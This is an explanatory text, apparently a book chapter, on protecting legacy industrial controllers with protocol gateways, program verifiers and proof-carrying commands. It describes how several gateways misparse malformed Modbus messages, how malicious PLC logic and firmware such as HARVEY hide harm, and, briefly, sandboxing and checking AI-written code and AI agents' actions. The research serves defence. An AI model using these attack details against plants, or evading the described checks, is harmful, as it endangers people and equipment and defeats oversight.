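The method works for power grids because engineers already had accurate models of them. Few owners of old chemical plants or waterworks have comparable models, so most can probably only use a few state rules, realistically.

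### Gateways that misread messages

A filter protects the PLC only if both interpret a message in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues tested how five protocol gateways interpret messages. These small boxes translate between the Ethernet and serial versions of Modbus and cost roughly 200 to 650 dollars. Vendors sell them as translators, not as security filters, but like a filter, a translator must first parse the message, and it often sits directly in front of a legacy PLC.

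The researchers sent 5,078 malformed Ethernet messages and 1,659 malformed serial messages to the three gateways that translate in real time. None discarded more than about 60 per cent of the bad Ethernet messages or 20 per cent of the bad serial ones. The gateways did better than these figures suggest, because a gateway can repair a bad message instead of discarding it.

The Nexcom NIO50 had a more serious fault. It discarded none of the bad Ethernet messages, and if the length field was wrong, it forwarded the original bytes without translating them. The Ethernet and serial versions of Modbus put their fields in different places, so the same bytes can be a read request on the Ethernet side and a write command on the serial side. In the researchers' example, a firewall that blocks unauthorised writes passes the message as a harmless read. The PLC then switches off the temperature and speed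 sensors and leaves the motor running. Nexcom replied that the product had reached end of life and would not be fixed, but it was still on sale in early 2020.

Moxa's MGate 5105 kept coils and registers in the same internal memory. By switching on a coil that didn't exist, the researchers raised a critical temperature threshold from 200.0 to 1,838.4 degrees. A firewall rule protecting the threshold's register would not have blocked the message, because it was formally a write to a coil. Moxa answered that the device was working as designed. Red Lion's DA10D, a gateway of the same type, stores coils and registers separately and did not have the problem.

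A filter in the wrong place can fail even when the gateway translates correctly. In the motor speed example, the request enters the gateway addressed to unit 1, register 4, and leaves addressed to unit 3, register 401. Requests to every device behind this gateway enter addressed to unit 1, so a firewall on the Ethernet side can't single out the motor unless it has a copy of the gateway's translation table, which somebody has to keep up to date. A filter on the serial side is safer because it reads the bytes that the PLC will receive. Rebuilding each message, as Badrignans and colleagues do, also removes most of the ambiguity if the rebuilding code is correct.

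The three real-time models also crashed. They stayed powered on but stopped translating after about 100, 2,000 and 3,000 test messages. At one message every half second, one model failed in less than a minute and another lasted about 25 minutes. The DA10D restarted when it received certain malformed read requests. Attackers exploited the dependence on such gateways in December 2015, when they opened breakers in Ukraine's power grid and then loaded corrupted firmware into the substations' gateways so that engineers could not close the breakers remotely.

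The MGate 5105 also did not meet Anderson's condition that a guard be tamper-proof. It sent its configuration over the network in an encrypted file that included the decryption key. Moxa released a patch in July 2020.

A dedicated security gateway may be better than these five inexpensive products, but its parser has to handle the same untidy protocols. A fault in that parser does more harm, because the owner relies on the gateway to catch bad messages.

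### Proving that the gateway works

Sabraoui, Hieb and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Machine-Checking Bump-in-the-Wire Security for Industrial Control Systems*, designed an authenticating gateway, aiming to prove properties of it. It runs on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. seL4's developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. In a US military research programme, engineers retrofitted an unmanned Boeing helicopter with seL4 to separate its components. Professional attackers who controlled some of those components could not reach the flight controls.

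The gateway consists of four isolated programs. One handles the trusted side, next to the legacy device, and another handles the untrusted network. A third checks that each message is correctly formed Modbus, and the fourth creates and verifies the authentication tags. A message from the network reaches the legacy device only if the format checker and the tag checker both approve it, so taking over the network-facing program is not enough to get a forged command through.

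Sabraoui and colleagues described this design in TLA+, a mathematical language for systems whose parts run at the same time, and used a model checker to search the states the design can reach. They checked invariants, which must hold in every state, for example that only a well-formed, valid Modbus message reaches the trusted side. They also checked liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, for example that the gateway forwards every valid message, because otherwise a gateway that blocked everything would count as secure.

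The result is narrower than a proof that the gateway is safe:

- The checker did not try every possible message, because there are far too many. It used messages chosen to cover the typical and extreme cases, including ones that were too long, too short or full of wrong characters. No single set of messages reached every state before the computer ran out of memory, so the researchers combined several runs.
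- The model replaces the cryptography with a function that returns "valid" or "invalid". Sabraoui and colleagues rely on earlier proofs for the cryptographic code and for the isolation that seL4 provides.
- They checked a design. Writing the gateway in C and proving that the code matches the design was left as the next step.

They also conclude that the gateway resists replayed messages. Each message includes a one-time number for that purpose, but none of the properties they list concerns replay, so they argued for this conclusion but did not verify it with the checker. The liveness properties guarantee only that a message eventually gets through, with no limit on the delay. Like YASIR, the gateway would pass a correctly tagged request for 1,800 rpm.

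Checking a design is still worth the effort. Sabraoui and colleagues cite an earlier model of the secure version of DNP3, a protocol that electric utilities use. The model revealed a previously unknown way to forge critical commands without the secret key.

The missing step, from design to running code, long took the most work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification has historically taken years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026 the AI company and its partner Theorem, which specialises in formal methods, reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the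 proofs run to 180 million lines, which is about 1.5 million per library.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software with random inputs, much as Balduzzi and colleagues did with the gateways. Random testing can find crashes but can't rule them out, as a proof can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. A Modbus message is at most a few hundred bytes, so the size limit would hardly matter for a gateway's parser.

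A proof of this kind would have caught only some of the gateways' faults. It would rule out the DA10D's restarts, which happened because malformed requests made the device read invalid memory addresses. It would not rule out the NIO50's fault, which was to forward the wrong bytes without crashing. That would require specifying what a correct translation is and proving that the code produces it. The proof might not rule out the failures after hundreds or thousands of messages either, since a proof that covers one message at a time gives little assurance about resources that run out gradually.

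The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design. The MGate 5105 runs Linux on an ARM processor, and the NIO50 runs FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a vendor would need new ones for each device, and probably after each firmware update too. Producing them would once have been infeasible, but it is much less of an obstacle if an AI system writes them.

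Machine-written proofs relax Anderson's condition that a guard be small enough to analyse completely, because nobody has to read 1.5 million lines if a small, trusted program checks them. People still have to read the statement that was proved and the model of the hardware. For the pump, the statement would be that the gateway never passes a value above 1,500 for register 4. If the drive's speed were really in register 5, the proof would still be valid, but it would not show that the speed is limited.

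## Checking a control program before the controller receives it

A command filter can block a request to run the pump at 1,800 rpm, but the PLC's own program could run it at that speed without any request. An intruder at the engineering station can upload such a program, and a list of permitted senders won't stop them, because the engineering station is on the list.

*A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) describes the Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV), a small computer on the cable that carries new programs to the PLC. TSV tests each program against the owner's safety properties and forwards only those that pass. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and checked code for Siemens PLCs. While TSV checks a new program, the PLC keeps running the old one, so the plant doesn't have to wait.

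### From the upload to a verdict

Programs reach the PLC as instruction lists, a kind of assembly language. Engineers mostly work in diagrams or higher-level languages, but their tools compile everything to this form, so TSV needs to read only one format. A single instruction can change several status flags as a side effect, so TSV translates the program into an intermediate language, writing out every effect separately. For example, an instruction that combines one input bit with a running result becomes seven lines.

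The next step is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. In McLaughlin and colleagues' example, a program takes a reading, halves it if it is above 10, and then adds 6 to get the output. The safety property is that the output never exceeds 12. Trying every reading would be hopeless, since a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values. TSV calls the reading $x$, follows both branches, and splits each one by whether the property holds:

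| Reading | Output | Above 12? |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le 6$ | $x + 6$ | no |
| $6 < x \le 10$ | $x + 6$ | yes |
| $10 < x \le 12$ | $x/2 + 6$ | no |
| $x > 12$ | $x/2 + 6$ | yes |

Four cases now cover all the readings. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, discards any case that no reading could produce. TSV checks only the outputs at the end of the scan. A program that switches on two conflicting outputs and then switches one off in the same scan does no harm, because the machinery receives only the final values.

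A PLC keeps values in memory from one scan to the next, so checking a single scan isn't enough. TSV builds a graph in which each node is a possible state of the PLC's memory and outputs, and each arrow is one scan. It starts with everything at zero, applies every case from the symbolic execution, keeps the cases that are possible from that state, and repeats from each new state. If a resulting state matches one already in the graph, TSV draws the arrow to the existing node instead of adding another. For one program, this merging cut the graph from 24 states to 12.

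Engineers write the safety properties in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For a crossing with two green lights, $g_1$ and $g_2$, the main property is:

$$G\,\neg(g_1 \wedge g_2)$$

$G$ means "in every state", so the formula is true only if the two lights are never green together. The logic can also express order, for instance that a yellow light always comes before a red one. A model checker then searches the graph for a path that breaks the property. TSV forwards the program if the checker finds no such path. Otherwise, it withholds the program and gives the operators the path as a counterexample.

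### Both directions green

The traffic-light program controls six lights at a crossing, recording the current phase in memory and using timers to end each phase. McLaughlin and colleagues added a few instructions that run the normal sequence once and then turn the lights green in both directions. Someone who watched only the first sequence would see nothing wrong.

TSV rejected the program and gave a counterexample two scans long. Timer 6 is on in the first scan and off in the second, while the other five timers are off. TSV then ran the translated program again with these timer values, checking the property after every line. The check failed immediately after the line that switches on the second green light. An operator can find the offending instruction this way even in deliberately obscure code, because the method depends only on what the program does.

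At a real crossing, the attack would take a full sequence of lights to appear. TSV can reach it sooner because it doesn't model the passage of time. On every scan, it checks both the case where a timer has run out and the case where it hasn't, so an attacker gains little by hiding sabotage behind a long timer. But TSV also checks sequences that real timers would never produce, so it could reject a program that is safe only because one timer is longer than another. It also can't check durations, such as a minimum time for the yellow light.

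### What the bound means

Counters are harder to check than timers. TSV tracks a counter's exact value, so every count can create a new state, and the graph may keep growing until TSV stops after a set number of scans, called the bound. With a bound of 10, the check covers every possible sequence of ten scans from start-up and nothing after that. If TSV reaches a point before the bound where every new state repeats an old one, the result holds for as long as the program runs.

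McLaughlin and colleagues measured these times for the traffic-light program:

| Step | Raspberry Pi (700 MHz) | Desktop (3.4 GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Build the graph, bound 10 | 1 minute | under 10 seconds |
| Build the graph, bound 14 | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Search the graph | at most 90 seconds | at most 10 seconds |

At bound 10, the whole check took less than three minutes on average, which is acceptable for a rare upload. In timings of all six case studies at bound 6, the slowest step was building the graph for a railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes. That graph had the fewest states of the six, but the solver had to process very long conditions.

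The Raspberry Pi took about 17 times as long at bound 14 as at bound 10, so each extra scan roughly doubled the time. If that continued, bound 20 would take about 18 hours. A computer eight times as fast could cover only three more scans in the same time.

McLaughlin and colleagues note that malicious code could evade the check by counting to 15 before breaking the rule. They suggest that the owner could also reject any program able to produce more than 14 outputs in a row without repeating one, and could raise that limit if the plant needs longer sequences. They note that Stuxnet's code used only three.

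This would work, but it could also reject legitimate programs, because a batch process with twenty steps or a drive that speeds up in small increments also produces a long series of different outputs. The rejection rule is also optional. By default, when TSV reaches its limit, it searches the part of the graph it has built and passes the program if it finds no violation there. An owner who never turns on the rule is therefore open to the attack.

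### What TSV cannot stop

McLaughlin and colleagues name three threats that TSV does not cover:

- **Forged sensor data.** A correct program will open the inlet valve of a full tank if the level sensor reports that the tank is empty.
- **Altered firmware.** Firmware is the PLC's built-in software, which runs the control program. If an attacker has replaced it, the PLC can ignore the verified program altogether.
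- **Insiders with physical access to the plant floor.** They can get at the PLC and at TSV itself.

TSV also needs a trustworthy alarm, because malware on an engineer's computer could hide a warning message. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest an analogue alarm like those used for machinery failures. When it sounds, an operator would download the counterexample over a serial cable. They also allow for a physical switch that bypasses TSV in an emergency.

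Another gap is that configuration values can change after the upload. TSV uses the values that arrive with a program, such as a maximum speed. If a later write command changes one of them in the PLC's memory, the earlier result may no longer hold. An owner would therefore need a command filter as well as a program verifier.

The design was meant to let the owner trust only the PLC and one small computer instead of the whole control network. But the software on that computer isn't small by Anderson's standard. McLaughlin and colleagues wrote nearly 18,000 lines of C++, and the computer also depends on Linux, a solver and a model checker. All of this software handles programs that may come from an attacker.

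### Proofs that cover every scan

A newer technique, k-induction, removes the need for a bound. It has two steps:

1. Check that no violation is possible in the first $k$ scans after start-up.
2. Assume $k$ safe scans in a row, starting from any memory contents at all, and check that the next scan must also be safe.

If both checks succeed, every scan is safe, however long the program runs. Suppose a program counts scans and breaks the rule on the fifteenth. A search of the first 14 scans finds no violation. But the second check allows any memory contents, including a counter that has already reached 14, so it fails and the tool doesn't certify the program. The second check can also fail for a harmless program, because it allows memory contents that never occur in practice.

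*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) uses this method to find ladder logic bombs, which are malicious PLC code that stays inactive until a trigger, such as a particular sensor reading or number of scans. ESBMC-PLC+ runs before deployment and not on a gateway, but it can be used to answer the same question as TSV. If a program contains a bomb, the counterexample is its trigger.

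On a public set of 60 water-treatment programs, the tool found all 30 bombs and took less than a second for each. It proved 29 of the 30 clean programs safe and couldn't decide on the other. Dantas and colleagues also disguised one trigger in several ways, including one that builds up over several scans. The tool found every version, while a simple search for suspicious patterns in the code found only the undisguised one.

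The bombs in the public set were inside function blocks, which are reusable pieces of program. One block correctly tested whether two numbers were equal, but also entered an endless loop if the first number was 12. Existing verifiers for ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language modelled on relay circuits, dropped the contents of function blocks during translation, so their translations of the clean and malicious programs were identical. TSV does translate function blocks, but a verifier could make the same mistake with any feature it doesn't support, so a gateway should refuse a program it can't translate completely.

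A harder test used 150 malicious programs modelled on a water-treatment plant. The tool found 149 of them with a looser translation that approximates some parts of the code, and 75 with the strict translation. In a later edition of the set, some of the programs use loops that repeatedly square a number. The tool found only 73 of those 150 programs with the looser translation, because the solver ran out of time.

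A gateway could refuse any program it can't finish checking in time, which would block bombs that rely on the check timing out. Engineers would then have to rewrite any legitimate program that the solver can't handle. Even a complete proof rules out only endless loops and violations of the properties the owner has stated. A bomb that slowly wastes chemicals would pass if no property limits chemical use.

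### When the source code is missing

Many owners have only the compiled program inside a machine they bought. Dong, Raj and colleagues (2026) present Ta'veren, a tool that works from compiled code, in *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*. They criticise TSV for exploring fewer paths to save time, which can make it miss violations.

Ta'veren relies on PLC programmers usually storing the program's current mode ("filling", "pump stopped") in a few variables that keep their values from scan to scan. It finds these variables and treats two moments as the same state if the variables and the outputs match. If it has identified the variables correctly, the number of states stays small enough for the tool to explore all of them.

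One of the test programs controls a water tank with a low-level sensor, a high-level sensor and a pump. The program restarts the pump whenever the low sensor reports low water, without checking the high sensor. If the low sensor jams or somebody tampers with it, the pump keeps running and may overflow the tank, even while the high sensor reports that the tank is full. Dong and colleagues call this a blind-trust vulnerability. The fix is to check both sensors before starting the pump.

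A verifier can't detect that a reading is forged, but it can require the program to behave safely when two sensors contradict each other. This partly covers the first threat on McLaughlin and colleagues' list, although an attacker who forges both readings consistently would still succeed. TSV could probably enforce the same rule, since it also checks every combination of inputs, but an engineer would have to think to write it.

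Dong and colleagues checked 22 compiled programs and found 23 violations, 17 of them from blind trust. Several of the traffic-light programs appear to be altered copies of a single example, with labels such as "short yellow", so these numbers are a poor guide to how common such faults are in working plants. Most of the programs took minutes to analyse, but two versions of a car wash took about ten hours each. Once Ta'veren has recovered the states, it checks them against the safety properties in under half a second.

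The main obstacle to using Ta'veren in a gateway is that it can't read the proprietary formats of Siemens and Rockwell, which together had about half of the PLC market when McLaughlin and colleagues built TSV. Users also have to tell it which memory locations hold sensor readings, and a missing sensor leaves the recovered states incomplete. Ta'veren assumes that nobody has tampered with the program. An attacker who knew how it recognises mode variables could perhaps hide one from it.

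### Who writes the safety properties

In TSV's design, process engineers write the properties, using the rules they already follow when they design the plant. These are the ones for the six case studies:

| Program | Safety properties |
|---|---|
| Temperature-style controller | The controlled quantity never exceeds a set value |
| Traffic light | Crossing directions are never green together; yellow comes before red |
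| Assembly line | No arm comes down until the belt stops; the belt doesn't move while an arm is down |
| Stacker | Nothing pushes the product out while the melter is working; no more items load once the platform is full |
| Parcel sorter | Only one arm extends at a time, and only after the barcode scan |
| Railway interlocking | Routes never conflict; the program reads no new inputs once its check has begun |

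Checking more properties takes little extra time because TSV can reuse most of the work of building the graph. Somebody has to be physically present to change the properties, for instance to plug in a USB key, so an attacker on the network can't loosen them before uploading a bad program. Engineers can accept this inconvenience because the properties change only when the machinery does.

Writing properties for a whole plant is harder than writing one-line examples like these. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a project between CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and GSI, a German research centre for heavy ions. One organisation formally verified the other's complete safety-critical PLC project, apparently for the first time anywhere. The project's report recommends such collaborations for organisations that lack their own experts, and says the work made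 the requirements more precise. Vendors' protected functions remain a problem because the verification tool can't read their contents, so experts have to model them separately.

Researchers have also tried to derive the rules automatically. According to Dong and colleagues, an earlier tool called VetPLC works out from a program's source code how events on different machines should follow one another. A project at Purdue University's PurSec laboratory, *Vetting PLC code to Find Physical Safety Violations*, aims to find such violations automatically by considering the plant's physical characteristics. But an automatically derived rule can only reflect the code or data it came from, so if a plant has always run its pump too fast, a rule based on its records will permit that speed.

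### Programs and properties written by AI

AI systems now write PLC programs, so verifiers will have to catch mistakes as well as sabotage. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each resulting program's behaviour with that of a reference program after every scan. About 84 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 72 per cent behaved correctly.

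The 2024 model GPT-4o wrote one faulty program for a shift register, which moves four stored bits along by one place at each pulse. The model put the assignments in the wrong order, so a new value spread through all four places at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans, and then a reset cleared them. Checking only the final scan missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that Chen and colleagues examined, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but brief errors are just as easy to miss. A safety property such as "these two valves are never open together" wouldn't catch the shift register error either, unless it happened to open both valves.

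*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that puts AI-written programs through a gate. The AI can revise a program as often as its budget allows, but any edit cancels all earlier check results. The gate also compares the finished file with the version that last compiled successfully, so the AI can't have one version checked and deliver another. TSV avoids this problem by forwarding the same program it has just checked.

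SemaPLC's programs passed an independent formal check on 72.6 per cent of 117 tasks, averaged across seven models. The best model reached 82.1 per cent. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80 per cent of its properties. That threshold is reasonable for comparing AI systems but far too lenient for a gateway, which should refuse a program that violates even one property.

Timers were a bigger problem for the formal checker. In a separate group of 32 programs that used timers, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties. TSV simplifies timers and does give an answer, but not about how long anything lasts.

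PLC engineers reviewed the 117 tasks, which came from an existing benchmark, and found defects in the properties of 43 of them, including wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are always true. A property that is always true lets every program through. Such mistakes would be at least as serious in a gateway, because a passing result would look the same to the owner whether or not the property was correct.

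Language models may help write the properties. *Cross-Model Evaluation of LLMs for Generating Formal Specification* (2025) explores using them to write formal conditions for monitoring industrial control systems, which takes a lot of work and expert knowledge to do by hand. Models can also write proofs, as Claude did for the open-source libraries. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of machine-checked proof for one stage of a compiler. The researchers guided it and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof. An earlier proof of about 4,200 lines for the same compiler took human experts several months.

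A proof can't make up for a badly chosen property. If an AI system drafts the properties, it therefore makes sense to have a process engineer read each one before it is loaded, and to keep TSV's rule that a person has to load them at the device.

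## Requiring a proof with each command

The Trusted Safety Verifier checks a control program once, and the result holds until someone uploads another program. A gateway that requires proofs has to check each command against the current state of the plant, such as the level in a tank. Tegmark and Omohundro don't work through an example as simple as a valve command.

### What a request would contain

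Suppose the owner puts a gate between the operator's screen and the PLC, and wires a separate level sensor straight into the gate. A request might look like this:

```
command:        open the inlet valve for 20 seconds
assumed state:  the level is at most 2.65 m
time:           14:03:07, valid for 2 seconds
certificate:    the level stays at or below 3.00 m, with the working
signature:      operator's screen
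```

The gate then does the following:

1. It checks the signature and the time. The time limit closes the gap in YASIR, where an attacker could hold back a genuine "open" and deliver it much later with a correct tag.
2. It reads its own sensor and adds the sensor's possible error. If the result is above the assumed level, the certificate describes an emptier tank than the real one, and the gate refuses.
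3. It works out from the command and its stored rule what has to be true, and checks that the certificate establishes exactly that.
4. It passes "open" to the PLC, and sends "close" itself when the 20 seconds are up.

The gateway has to close the valve itself because many old controllers accept only "open" and "close" commands, with no duration. If the gateway loses power after sending "open", the valve may stay open, so the safety of a design like this depends heavily on how the gateway fails.

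### The tank in numbers

Take a tank with a base of 2 m² whose level must never exceed 3.0 m. The sensor reads 2.60 m and may be wrong by 0.05 m, so the real level could be 2.65 m. The inlet delivers at most 0.02 m³ per second, which raises the level by 0.01 m per second. The valve takes up to 5 seconds to close, and the gate assumes full flow throughout, which adds 0.05 m. It also assumes that nothing flows out. The highest possible level is:

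$$h_{\max} = h + e + \frac{q}{A}\,(t + c)$$

Here $h$ is the reading, $e$ the sensor error, $q$ the inflow, $A$ the base area, $t$ the opening time and $c$ the closing time.

| Request | Reading | Error | Opening | Closing | Highest level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2.60 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.05 m | 2.90 m | pass |
| 40 s | 2.60 m | 0.05 m | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 3.10 m | refuse |

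The longest opening the gate would allow is 30 seconds.

Every number is conservative, so the gate refuses some safe commands. For example, it refuses a 40-second opening even when the drain is open and removing at least 0.01 m³ per second, although the level would then rise half as fast and reach 2.875 m at most.

The gate also has to keep a record of the requests it has passed. Two 20-second requests that arrive within a second of each other would both pass on the same reading of 2.60 m. If the two openings ran back to back, the valve would be open for the 40 seconds that the gate has just refused. The gate should either refuse a second request until the first opening is over, or let the new request replace the time remaining on the old one.

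### A signature, a sum and a proof

People use "proof" for several different checks, and a gate for the tank could use any of these:

| Check | What the gate does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Confirms that the holder of a key approved the request | This sender asked for exactly this opening |
| Arithmetic test | Puts the numbers into the formula and compares the result with 3.0 m | The level stays within the limit, if the formula and its inputs describe the tank |
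| Logical proof | Follows a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion | The conclusion is true in every case the assumptions allow |

The certificate is redundant for this tank. The gateway has the formula and the sensor, so it can do the calculation faster than it can read the certificate. Without the certificate, the gateway is a command filter with a good state rule.

A certificate is useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Switching commands on a power grid are a good candidate because Lin and colleagues' calculation took 200 milliseconds on their largest model grid. The sender could do that calculation and attach the resulting voltages and angles to the command. The gateway would then only need to substitute them into the power equations once and compare the flows with the limits. This doesn't fully prove that the command is safe, because the equations can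 have more than one solution and the grid might settle into a different one.

A logical proof is useful when the sender wants to do something the stored formula doesn't cover, such as filling for 40 seconds with the drain open. The sender could prove that this keeps the level under 3.0 m, but only by assuming that the drain is open and passes 0.01 m³ per second. If the drain is stuck shut, the level could reach 3.10 m, so the gate would need a sensor on the drain as well. In general, more elaborate proofs let a gate permit more actions, but the gate must also confirm more facts.

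A proof can also show that a command is permitted. Suppose the plant manager authorises the shift leader to grant access to the valves, and the shift leader authorises a contractor to operate this one until Friday. With proof-carrying authorisation, the contractor's request could include both signed statements and a short derivation showing that together they permit the opening. This proof would be valid even if the tank were already full, because it covers permission and not safety. Research on proving access rights goes back at least to *Distributed Proving in Access-Control Systems* by Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2005). *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) cites that paper in proposing that a server verify an AI agent's claims about an action instead of trusting the model's explanation.

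### The receiver writes the theorem

Proof-carrying code, developed in the 1990s, solves a version of this problem. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted the core of an operating system to run fast programs from untrusted users. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the user attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The operating system then computes the exact statement that needs proving from the program it received, and checks the proof against that statement.

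This order of events protects against tampering. If someone changes the program in transit, the statement to be proved changes too, and the old proof almost certainly fails. If someone changes both the program and the proof so that the proof still works, the new program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee therefore needed no cryptography.

The method was tested on four packet filters, which are small programs that pick out certain network messages. On a 175 MHz workstation, checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds and used less than 25 kilobytes of working memory. The checker was about five pages of C. Each filter and its proof together took up 385 to 1,024 bytes.

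The gateway should itself state the theorem that a command's proof must establish. If the sender stated it, a hijacked screen could attach a valid proof about a 10-second opening to a command for 40 seconds. Proofs protect less well against tampering. An attacker who changes "open for 20 seconds" to "open for 5 seconds" and attaches a new proof breaks no rule about the tank level but may still ruin a batch of product. Anyone can construct a proof of a true statement, so the gateway also needs a signature to show who sent the command.

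A gate must also check a proof for every command, whereas Necula and Lee's method checks each program once, and a filter then handles thousands of messages. A few milliseconds per check hardly matter for a valve that moves twice a day. Sending the proof to the site may take longer, since a 9,600-baud line needs about a second to carry 1,000 bytes.

### Proving the test in advance

Most of the proving can happen before any command arrives. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a mathematical model of a machine and its controller, prove with a theorem prover that the model is safe, and derive from that proof a short test to run on the real machine. Their running example happens to be a water tank. The controller chooses $f$, the rate at which the level changes, and gets its next chance to change it after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. With $x$ for the current level and $m$ for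 the maximum, the test is:

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

In their example, the lower limit is the capacity of the drain. The upper limit keeps the level from rising so fast that the tank would overflow before the controller next acts. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a tank that starts between empty and full stays in that range, however many times the controller acts. The tank above has 0.35 m to spare in the worst case and its level rises by 0.01 m per second, so the valve has 35 seconds. Closing takes five of those, leaving the same 30 seconds as before.

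This is probably the best way to bring proofs to a command gate. One proof, done in advance, shows that the quick arithmetic test is enough, so nobody has to send a proof with each request. The mathematical guarantee covers only the model, however, and Mitsch and Platzer's model ignores, for example, the effect of the water level on the flow.

ModelPlex therefore also compares the sensor readings with what the model allows. When they disagree, the proof no longer applies to the real machine, and ModelPlex switches to a safe fallback action. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee the fallback only if the machine's departure from the model stays within a known bound, and without such a bound it may not work.

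*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives another reason to place the check before the actuator. If a monitor catches a wrong decision before it reaches the actuator, the decision has had no physical effect, and the fallback can simply replace it. Chan and Zhou's protection agent has a harder task because it reverses commands that have already taken effect.

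ModelPlex's tests use exact real numbers, while computers round, so according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the tests can't run directly on a real machine without error. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by generating machine code from the proved model and using intervals in place of exact numbers, so that rounding can't turn a failed test into a pass.

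They tried VeriPhy on off-the-shelf robot hardware. An untrusted program chooses the robot's speed, and a sandbox approves the choice only if it meets this condition:

$$(d \ge \varepsilon V \;\wedge\; 0 \le v^{+} \le V) \;\vee\; v^{+} = 0$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $V$ the top speed and $v^{+}$ the speed the program commands. The robot may always stop, but it may drive only if it couldn't reach the obstacle before the next check, even at top speed. Bohrer and colleagues treat stopping as instantaneous because the robot is slow compared with its braking power. That simplification doesn't work for a valve that needs 5 seconds to close.

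The VeriPhy paper also lists what an owner still has to trust, including about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers, the software that solves arithmetic problems, a handwritten parser, and the assumption that the untrusted program can't write into the sandbox's memory. A gateway meets that assumption more easily than VeriPhy does because it is a separate computer.

The sandbox doesn't need information about how the untrusted program reaches its decisions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same technique to a car driven by a neural network. In its simplest example, the monitor checks the car's position and new speed against a short formula. Because such a check uses only inputs and outputs, it also suits owners of legacy equipment who have lost the PLC's source code.

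### When the proof is valid and the tank overflows

The certificate for the 20-second opening is correct for any tank level up to 2.65 m. Suppose the gateway's sensor has jammed at 2.60 m and the real level is 2.95 m. The gateway passes the command, and the water can reach 3.20 m. A more rigorous proof would not prevent this, because the error is in the sensor reading.

Taking the tank level from the PLC instead of a separate sensor would be worse, because a PLC running malicious firmware could report any level the attacker liked. *Distributed Just-Ahead-Of-Time Verification of Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures* describes HARVEY, malicious PLC firmware that Zonouz, Davis and colleagues built as a demonstration. HARVEY sends harmful commands to the equipment while calculating the measurements that operators expect to see. On a test bed that simulated a power grid, it pushed the grid's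 frequency past its safety margin while the operator's screen looked normal.

Zonouz and colleagues suggest several defences, including a device between the PLC and the plant that monitors sensor readings and commands. It would check whether the commands meet safety requirements that the operators define and whether they are consistent with the readings.

At the tank, such a gate would sit on the valve's wire. Because the wire can't carry a certificate, the operator's screen could send the certificate over the network straight to the gate, which would connect the wire only during the approved 20 seconds. If the PLC tried to open the valve at any other time, the valve would stay closed.

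Comparing sensor readings with the model, as in ModelPlex, catches some bad readings. After a 20-second opening, the level should have risen by about 0.20 m. But the formula allows for any amount of outflow, so a reading that stays at 2.60 m could mean that the sensor has jammed or that the drain is open. The gate needs the drain's position or a second level sensor to tell these apart. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise suggest checking several sensors against each other.

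If the sensor works but maintenance staff have fitted a larger pump that delivers 0.03 m³ per second, the 20-second opening could end at 3.025 m, which is over the limit. The gate might not detect the change from one opening. The level would rise by 0.30 m, but a normal rise of 0.20 m can also measure 0.30 m if the readings before and after the opening are each off by 0.05 m.

A missing hazard is harder to detect than a wrong number. The tank's rule covers only the level, so if the tank contains acid and the inlet now carries something that reacts with it, the 20-second opening still passes with a valid certificate. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) distinguishes validation from verification for Copilot, a tool that NASA uses to write safety monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Engineers have to validate a monitor by confirming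 that it enforces the properties they intended, and verify it by confirming that the compiled code does what the monitor's description requires. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the code matches the description. Identifying the acid hazard is part of validation, so the people who write the rule have to do it.

### Proofs attached to an AI agent's actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the closest published design to a gateway that requires a proof with each command. The design is for AI agents that book trips, spending money and sending documents on someone's behalf. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a list of approved tools. Each tool use must come with a proof, written in the Lean proof language, that the action respects a contract.

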